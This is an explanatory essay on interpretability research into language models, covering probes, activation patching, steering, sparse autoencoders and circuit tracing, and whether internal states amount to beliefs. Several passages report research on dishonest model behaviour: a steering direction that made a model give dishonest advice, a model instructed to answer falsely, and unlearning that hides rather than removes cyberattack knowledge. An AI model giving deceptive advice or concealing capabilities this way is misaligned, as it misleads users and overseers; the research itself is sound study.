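# Representations and beliefs as targets of interpretability research on language models

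## How do researchers look inside a language model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, in terms a person can understand. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its answers alone seldom show how it produced them, so researchers also examine the numbers it computes along the way. They use the same few tools but disagree about what to look for. Some look for representations, which are internal states that stand for things such as Paris or sadness. Others look for states that function as beliefs that something is true or probable.

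### From text to numbers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Suppose the sentence "Oslo is in Norway" becomes four tokens, one for each word. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, and then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as slowly adjusting the network's weights, over millions or billions of examples, until those predictions become good.

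A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer when it processes a particular text. If a model can complete "Oslo is in" with "Norway", whatever makes this possible is in the weights even when the model isn't running. The activations for that text exist only when the model runs on it.

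Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "Norway" can draw on the vector at "Oslo". The MLP works on each position separately. In models that write text from left to right, attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Norway" is the first that can draw on all four words. Researchers studying a whole statement therefore often take their reading at the last token.

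Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step in a form equivalent to this, where a is the activation that enters the layer:

a′ = a + Attention(a)

a″ = a′ + MLP(a′)

The running vector is called the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so the stream after layer 20 is the starting vector plus the outputs of the first twenty layers. (The equations leave out a rescaling step.) In Llama-2-7B, a small model by present standards, the stream at each position holds 4,096 numbers. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can read part of the stream, remove or add something, and run the later layers on the result.

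### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations at a city's name carry information about the country. The researcher runs the model on some hundreds of sentences about cities, saves the activation at each city's name from one layer, and labels it 1 if the city is Norwegian and 0 if it is not. Then comes the fitting of a formula:

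p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here a is the activation and w is a list of numbers of the same length. The product w·a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w·a + b is 0, then p = 0.5, and if it is 2, p is about 0.88. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the model. One can think of w as a direction in the space of activations, and of the probe as measuring how far an activation lies along that direction.

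If the probe gives a high p for Oslo without having been trained on any sentence about Oslo, then the activations contain something that separates Norwegian cities from others. This could be the country, but it could also be a spelling pattern or how often the name appears in English text. The procedure also doesn't establish that p is the model's probability as well as the probe's.

A more basic worry is that the probe may have learned the answers itself. A classifier with enough capacity can memorise which words go with which labels, using the activation only to tell the words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They added a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Because the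 tags are random, a probe can do well on the control task only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by only a tenth of a point on the real tags, but by more than twenty points on the random ones. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but clearly more selective on the second.

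The equivalent test for the Oslo probe is to toss a coin for each city and train a second probe to predict the results. If the second probe does about as well on new sentences about the same cities, the first probe's success is only weak evidence about what the model represents.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task, so the probe must have learned them itself. The paper describes a probe that reached 74 percent on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The objection seems fair, since an activation that identifies the word already supplies much of what the random task needs. Later work designs controls to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought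 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the concern was that probes were detecting only where in a chain of reasoning a state came from, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than this control.

### Present or used

A probe that passes its controls shows that the activations contain certain information, but later layers may not use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

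Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from each activation its component along the probe's direction:

a_new = a − ((a·w)/(w·w)) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

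| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The word to be predicted was visible in these runs, but the drop was still under one point when it was hidden. Probes identified named entities more accurately than any other property, but named entities mattered far less to BERT's predictions than fine part of speech. Removal is imprecise, however. Erasing fine part of speech removed 585 directions, and the random column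 shows how much damage comes from removing that many directions at random.

Interpretability methods are easier to test on a task whose proper solution is known in advance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Cutting the one attention link from a closing bracket back to its opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link reduced it by about one. Other interventions suggested, however, that the depth information helps determine where the attention should go.

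Information can be present in a model even when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that identified the correct answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had just answered incorrectly. A model may also use information that a probe fails to find. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping some activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

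### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The recipe in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, carries over easily to Oslo:

1. Run the model on "Kyoto is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "Oslo is in", but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the model's scores for "Norway" and "Japan" with those from an ordinary run.
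4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose "Norway" normally scores 6 points higher than "Japan" but scores 4 points lower after the patch. The patch then has an effect of 10 points, so the copied activation carried something the model uses to choose a country. This test can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and both have a place as the answer, so it cannot detect the parts of the model that process English or recognise a question about location.

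The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply "Norway", corrupting one of them doesn't change the answer, so an important component seems to have no role. Real models do contain such backups, which in one study made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution.

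Overwriting a whole activation transfers everything it encodes about Kyoto. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test by swapping only the part of the activation that supposedly encodes one attribute. If researchers swap Tokyo's continent into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" if they make the same swap during "People in Paris speak". The score averages success on these two requirements, so a method gains little by finding a part of the activation that changes every attribute.

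Steering needs no second run to copy from. It adds a chosen direction v to the activation, with a strength α:

a_new = a + αv

A common choice of v is the difference between two averages, here the average activation at Norwegian city names minus the average at Japanese ones. The w of a trained probe can also be used. If adding v during "Kyoto is in" raises the score of "Norway", the direction influences the output, which the probe alone could not show. Researchers have made models refuse or accept requests with a single direction found in this way. But Barez and colleagues warn that adding a direction can change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another. Successful steering shows that the output responds to the direction, but not how the model arrives at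 "Norway" without intervention.

### Sparse autoencoders

With the tools so far, somebody has to decide beforehand to look for countries. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. Its motivation is that single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller network with two halves:

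z = ReLU(E·a + c) (the encoder)

â = D·z + d (the decoder)

The encoder turns the activation a into a much longer list z, the sparse code, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of z says how strongly one feature is active. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions, the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in z. For Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues went from 4,096 numbers to 16,384 features. Training makes this loss small:

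loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term increases with reconstruction error. The second adds up the magnitudes of the entries of z, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Designers usually also fix the length of D's columns, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening those columns, without reducing the number of active features.

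For "Oslo is in Norway", perhaps a few dozen of the 16,384 features would be active at the last token. The features come without labels, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active, sees that they mention fjords, Bergen and the krone, and labels it "Norway". This label is a guess, which steering or patching can test. The reconstruction also always loses some information, which the analysis therefore misses.

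*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these tools to study Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. The researchers broke a true/false probe down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped the answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random features. Most of the flips went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so the shared features influenced the answer without making it more accurate.

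A probe might separate Norwegian cities from the rest and beat its control, patching might change the model's answer about Oslo from Norway to Japan, and an autoencoder might find a feature that someone labels "Norway". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "representation" only for an internal state that stands for something, not for any pattern of activity. He also distinguishes having the concept of a thing from taking a statement about it to be true. The methods produce directions, scores and changes in output, which leave open whether the model represents Norway in this sense and whether it takes the statement that Oslo is in Norway to be true.

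## What separates a belief from a representation?

Much machine-learning writing counts any activation as a representation, and saying that a model represents Norway in that sense tells us very little about the model. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word in a stronger sense, for a state that helps explain how a system performs a task. An explanation of this kind might be that the model would have got the answer wrong if it hadn't represented Norway.

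### Three conditions for a representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this stronger sense into conditions that researchers can test. Take a model S and a task D, which is a set of inputs with some measure of how good each output is. For each input s the model computes an activation h(s) at a chosen layer, and h(D) is the whole collection of these activations. Let Z be a property of the inputs, such as the country of the city they mention. Then h(D) represents Z if three conditions hold:

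1. Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
2. Use: S uses this information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

The amount of information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the country before one sees the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the cities are Norwegian and half Japanese, H(Z) is one bit. If the activation always determines the country, H(Z | h) is zero and the activation carries the full bit. A probe's expected loss can't fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss on new examples shows that the activation carries information about the country. Harding therefore takes the first condition to hold exactly when somebody can find a successful probe.

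Something can carry information about a thing without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map depends on it. To test whether a model uses the information an activation carries about a property Z, Harding proposes making Z harder to read from the activation, leaving everything else in it alone, and checking whether the model's output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers read Z from the activation. Harding therefore proposes reducing what every plausible stand-in for those layers could read, for instance every successful linear probe. Which probes count as plausible stand-ins is still an open problem.

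The third condition is there to explain failures. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is in fact a noun. An activation that leads the later layers to treat Oslo as a Japanese city misrepresents Oslo, whereas smoke without fire is unusual but doesn't misrepresent anything.

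Yetman leaves this condition out. A traveller who holds the map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map, and an inaccurate map can serve perfectly well for some journeys. Whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure, since that also depends on how the system uses it. This seems right about explanation. Belief needs the possibility of error all the same, because a belief can be false. (Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.)

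### A proposition and an attitude towards it

A Norway feature could meet all three conditions without the model believing anything about Norway. The content of a belief is a proposition, which can be true or false, and "Norway" on its own is neither. A list of active concepts doesn't specify a proposition either, because "Oslo is in Norway, not Sweden" and "Oslo is in Sweden, not Norway" contain the same concepts, but only the first is true.

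A belief also involves a particular attitude to the proposition. One can believe that Oslo is in Norway, suppose it for the sake of argument, imagine it or want it to be so. Credence is the graded form of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance is one in four. All of these states represent something. According to Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, belief differs from supposing, imagining and wanting because its standard of correctness is truth. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not a mistake merely because you aren't, but believing it would be, even if the belief gave you confidence in the kitchen.

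Supposing is like imagining in this respect. A person can suppose that Oslo is in Sweden, work out which currency its shops would take, and then drop the supposition without having made a mistake. Desires differ from beliefs in another way, because a person tries to change the world to fit a desire but should change a belief to fit the world.

Hofweber and colleagues use this standard to argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. They don't dispute that it may have representations, or even a detailed model of the world. But training shaped those states to predict text, so a false world model that predicted the text better would not be defective just for being false. They think further training that rewards truthful answers can turn these states into beliefs, because it makes truth part of what the states are supposed to achieve.

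One weakness of the argument is that human beliefs would seem to fail the test too if the original target of selection fixed the standard of correctness. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use this comparison to answer a simpler objection, that a model which only predicts sequences can't know anything. A standard that depends on training history also creates a practical problem, because two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, and no probe would detect the difference.

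Beliefs can be stored or active. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, whereas judging that France has won more medals than Australia happens at a particular moment. Chalmers locates stored attitudes in a network's weights and active ones in its activations. A probe reads activations, so it finds at most an active judgement.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

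Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for judging a candidate: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right. For yes-or-no beliefs, researchers can count correct answers. For credences they need a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which in its simplest form gives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false, where x is the credence. A credence of 0.9 that Oslo is in Norway gets a penalty of 0.01, while the same credence that Oslo is in Sweden gets 0.81. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs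 instead, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe something false. But it is very hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet should reasonably believe.

Researchers have to test a probe on easy questions with settled answers, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. But accuracy on such questions isn't enough to show that the probe has found truth. In any set of them, truth goes together with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, and the probe may have found one of those instead. Some probes that looked accurate failed when researchers added sentences containing "not".

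Testing for coherence rules out some of these false candidates. If the tag gives "Oslo is in Norway" a credence of 0.95, it should give "Oslo is not in Norway" 0.05 and "Norway contains Oslo" 0.95. "Oslo is in Norway and Kyoto is in Japan" should get no more than 0.95. The tag must also be able to apply to such combinations. Without some coherence there would be no good answer to what the model believes, because the answer would change with the wording. Researchers can check coherence even where nobody knows the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the credences for the two should add up to 1. But a tag can be coherent without marking belief. A tag that tracked what is true in a consistent novel where Oslo belongs to Sweden would also pass.

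The third standard, uniformity, requires that researchers be able to read the tag in the same way across subjects such as cities, numbers and medicines. Otherwise they couldn't use a probe fitted to statements about cities to learn what the model takes to be true in medicine, where they might need to know. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is a practical requirement. A model might track truth with a different mechanism for each topic, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. What counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. If the truth of a compound sentence appears only in later layers, a method that accounts for this could still read every sentence by one rule. Uniformity alone can't identify beliefs, since a state that tracked whether a sentence was grammatical could work equally well on every topic.

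The model must also use the tag, meaning that the tag affects the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model ordinarily recommends the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, that is evidence of use. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", but a belief has no fixed effect on what a system writes. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. Use alone also doesn't make a representation a belief, since a model uses its representations of plurals too.

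All four standards come in degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and a model's truth tag might work for most topics but not all. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the better a state meets the four standards, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. The standards partly overlap with Harding's conditions for representation. Accuracy corresponds to information, and the two versions of use are similar. A truth tag also automatically meets the condition that misrepresentation be possible, because it can mark a false sentence as true. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's conditions, which cover representations in general.

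### Testing three states

Suppose researchers find three states in a model that has just read "Oslo is in Norway". The first is an Oslo feature. The second is active for any sentence in the prompt, so it shows only that the model has read the sentence. The third marks the sentence as true.

| Standard | Oslo feature | State that registers reading | State that marks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Equally active for true and false sentences about Oslo | Equally active for true and false sentences in the prompt | Separates true sentences from false ones |
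| Coherence | Doesn't distinguish "is in Norway" from "is not in Norway" | Active for both, if the prompt contains both | High for one, low for the other |
| Uniformity | Limited to Oslo | Works on every topic, but doesn't track truth | Works on cities, sums and medicines |
| Use | Helps the model continue a text about Oslo | Helps the model repeat or quote the prompt | Affects advice, such as which currency to take to Oslo |

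A state that registers which sentences appeared in the prompt meets Harding's conditions for a representation. It carries information about the prompt, the model uses it when asked for a quotation, and it could be active by mistake for a sentence that never appeared. It might contribute to a belief, but the belief would be that the text contains a certain sentence, not that the sentence is true. A state that registered how common a sentence was in the training data would be harder to distinguish from a belief that the sentence is true. True statements about well-known capitals are presumably more common than false ones, so on an ordinary test set the state could seem to track truth quite accurately.

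The state that marks truth could be tracking whatever the model is currently assuming, which would make it closer to supposition than to belief. Researchers could test this by asking the model to suppose that Oslo is in Sweden. If the state is belief-like, it should still mark "Oslo is in Norway" as true while some other state tracks the supposition.

### Three theories of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many philosophers don't think belief requires an internal representation of truth. What a researcher should look for depends partly on which theory of belief is right.

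Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which these states can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. An interpretability researcher who accepts this theory should look for the state with the content "Oslo is in Norway", then alter it and check whether the model's inferences and choices change accordingly. The search for a truth tag fits most naturally with this theory.

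Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a set of dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, believing P means tending to do whatever would get you what you want in a world where P and your other beliefs are true. A model that believed Oslo was in Norway would say so when asked, infer that the mayor of Oslo works in Norway, and book a flight to Norway for someone visiting Oslo. Some dispositionalists, including Eric Schwitzgebel, add dispositions to have conscious experiences, and treat a system with only some of the relevant dispositions as a borderline case. On this view, a researcher should vary the wording, the task and the stakes, and see how far the pattern holds. Internal evidence can still help, because the pattern is more likely to extend to untested cases if one mechanism produces the answer in all the tested ones. But finding an internal marker that the model uses to label P as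 true wouldn't establish that it believes P if it failed to act accordingly.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they make good sense of its behaviour as a whole, a view Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini associate with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. The interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, because a model that writes "Oslo is in Sweden" may have a false belief, or it may have a true belief and the aim of misleading someone. One worry is that a thermometer would count as having beliefs. Dennett's answer is that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. On this view, the researcher looks for the set of beliefs and goals that best accounts for the model's outputs across many situations. This needn't rule out looking inside the model. David Lewis, who set out a related programme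 in 1974, allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, and Chalmers proposes a version for AI that starts from the computational facts, including weights and activations.

The theories agree about some systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combined a language model with a file of sentences recording what it had observed. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. The sentences in its file can be true or false and they affect what it does, which is enough for Fodor's kind of representationalism. Its behaviour is also hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on most theories, such agents have beliefs.

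A language model without such a file is a harder case. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find strong evidence for internal representations but inconclusive evidence for stable dispositions to act. They argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. If so, a successful probe answers only part of the question of whether the model has beliefs. Some philosophers go further and argue that only behaviour can settle it.

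### Setting aside the question of minds

Much interpretability research doesn't need to settle whether models have minds, and philosophers have offered several terms that leave the question open. One is Chalmers's "generalised propositional attitudes", which include states that function somewhat like beliefs and desires in systems that may have no mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. The term also covers states whose content isn't structured like a sentence, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can still be right or wrong about the world.

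"Quasi-belief" is a narrower term. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that Oslo is in Norway if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The prefix is easy to misread as a denial that they are. The term also doesn't help much with internal states, because a truth tag that never affected behaviour wouldn't be a quasi-belief.

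In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel uses "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness, and changes nothing else about the concept. He expects that people will forget to pronounce the asterisk, which he considers forgivable. Someone can accept that a model believes* that Oslo is in Norway and still argue about whether belief* is a matter of inner states or of behaviour. For interpretability, that question is often more pressing than the one about consciousness, because the answer determines which experiments are worth doing.

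### Three senses of "belief"

Papers on language models also use "belief" for different things, often without making the difference explicit. Suppose a model is reading a text that might be a travel guide or a novel in which Sweden has annexed Norway. It reads the sentence "Oslo is in Sweden", and a little later reads about Ingrid, a character who doesn't know about the annexation and thinks Oslo is still in Norway.

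So far in this section, a model's belief has meant what the model takes to be true. The model may still take Oslo to be in Norway throughout a novel that places it elsewhere, since the fiction doesn't change where Oslo actually is.

Other papers use "belief" for a posterior, meaning the probabilities assigned to hidden possibilities after taking the evidence into account. Here the hidden possibility is what kind of text this is. Suppose the probability of a novel is 0.1 at the start, and that the sentence has a probability of 0.5 at this point in the novel but only 0.001 in a travel guide. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a novel:

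(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

The sentence makes it almost certain that the text is a novel, but no more likely that Oslo is really in Sweden. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a capable enough model could form such hypotheses about what produced its text. A posterior over these hypotheses can include a credence in a proposition, such as that the text is a novel. But an experiment that finds this posterior hasn't thereby found a tag for the truth of the sentences in the text.

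The third kind of belief is one that the model attributes to somebody else. Representing that Ingrid thinks Oslo is in Norway helps the model predict what she will say next, even though she is wrong in the novel. A probe that decodes "Oslo is in Norway" from the activations at this point could be detecting either the model's own view or Ingrid's. Because the two agree, the probe's output alone can't show which one it detected.

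## What can be learned without speaking of beliefs?

Many questions in interpretability research don't depend on whether "Oslo is in Norway" is the model's own view or one it attributes to someone else. Researchers may want to know whether the model has a concept of Norway, how it represents Norway and Sweden in relation to each other, which layers it uses to get from "Oslo" to "Norway", or how further training changed any of this. They can study these questions without sorting statements into true and false or choosing a theory of belief. This helps most when nobody yet knows which statements are true. For example, researchers can trace how a model arrives at its forecast of next year's election, even though they can't yet label the forecast true or false and train a probe on that label.

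### Concepts as directions

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that an activation further along the direction represents the concept more strongly. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Position Paper*, write an activation as a weighted sum:

a = u₁b₁ + u₂b₂ + u₃b₃ + …

Each b is the direction for one concept, and each u is the strength of that concept in the text. At the end of "Oslo is in Norway", the Norway direction might have a strength of 5 and the direction for French cooking a strength of 0. If activations have this form, that explains why such simple tools work. A linear probe reads one direction, steering adds one, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover all of them.

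Golechha and Dao examined a direction for dishonesty in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Adding it at a single layer made the model give dishonest advice on all 20 of their test questions. For example, the model advised against admitting to a boss that you had taken credit for a colleague's work. How the direction did this was harder to establish. It did not seem to work simply by making dishonest words more likely, because when the researchers converted it straight into word probabilities, "fake" ranked first with less than 1 percent, and the fragments "ango" and "rub" were not far behind. It also did not seem to work only by changing the first word from "Yes" to "No" and letting the rest of the answer follow, because the direction had to be added at later positions too.

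Golechha and Dao point out that it is also unclear whether every concept has its own direction. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that some models represent the days of the week in a circle. The days form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and a single direction cannot represent that order. A probe for "Tuesday" would still work, because a straight line can separate one point on the circle from the others, but a researcher who stopped at that probe would miss the circular arrangement.

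Some tools don't require researchers to choose a concept beforehand. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to an activation affect the model's later computation, averages this over many positions, and uses the average to translate activations at intermediate layers into words. Some positions contribute mostly noise. To address this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a newer version in October that sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings.

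Researchers can also compare a model's parts before and after training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer would want to know this whether or not the hidden knowledge counts as a belief.

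### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing is a method for studying how one concept leads to another inside a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have seen enough similar sentences to go straight to "Austin".

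The method starts by training a second network to imitate the model's MLPs:

z_k = JumpReLU(E_k·a_k)

ŷ_n = D_(1→n)·z₁ + D_(2→n)·z₂ + … + D_(n→n)·z_n

Here a_k is the activation at layer k, and z_k is the list of features active there. JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero. ŷ_n estimates what the MLP at layer n adds to the residual stream. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, predicts the MLPs' outputs from the activations it reads, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it reads. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

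Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model made of parts that people can label, but it is only a rough copy of the original. On an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next word matched the original's in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original gave one word a probability above 80 percent. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining error back in as a term that nobody can interpret, and keep attention as it was in the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but the copy may still reach them by a different mechanism.

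With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = z_s × w_(s→t)

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can have millions of these links, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They also group features with similar meanings by hand.

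In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that makes the model name a capital. The Texas group and the name-a-capital group together activate features for saying "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut in parallel with this route.

"Dallas" isn't a proposition, so it gives the model nothing to believe. One could say that the model believes Dallas is in Texas, but this explains "Austin" no better than the link between the two groups of features does. It would, however, add predictions about other prompts. A model with this belief should deny that Dallas is in Oklahoma, and should know which state's governor a resident of Dallas can vote for. The graph describes only one prompt, so it can't be used to check these predictions.

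The features for naming a capital are closer to an aim than to a belief, because they concern what kind of word comes next, and no fact about the world could make them false. One could again describe the last step as a belief, in this case that Austin is the capital of Texas. This description would have the same benefit as before and lack the same evidence.

Because the graph comes from a copy, Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital group, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California ones, found by running the same prompt with "Oakland", and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps where the new place wasn't a US state needed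 a stronger intervention.

The altered model would write "Sacramento" if it believed that Dallas is in California, but also if it were only supposing so, or if its later layers looked up the capital of whichever state is active and ignored Dallas altogether. The lookup alone is enough to explain the answer. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to keep the swap in place and ask another question, such as whether the drive from Dallas to Houston crosses a state line.

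The study's other well-known example involves belief even less. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but doing so at any other position had no effect. The everyday word for this would be "intends". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at.

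These examples are also the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimates that the analysis takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs also can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

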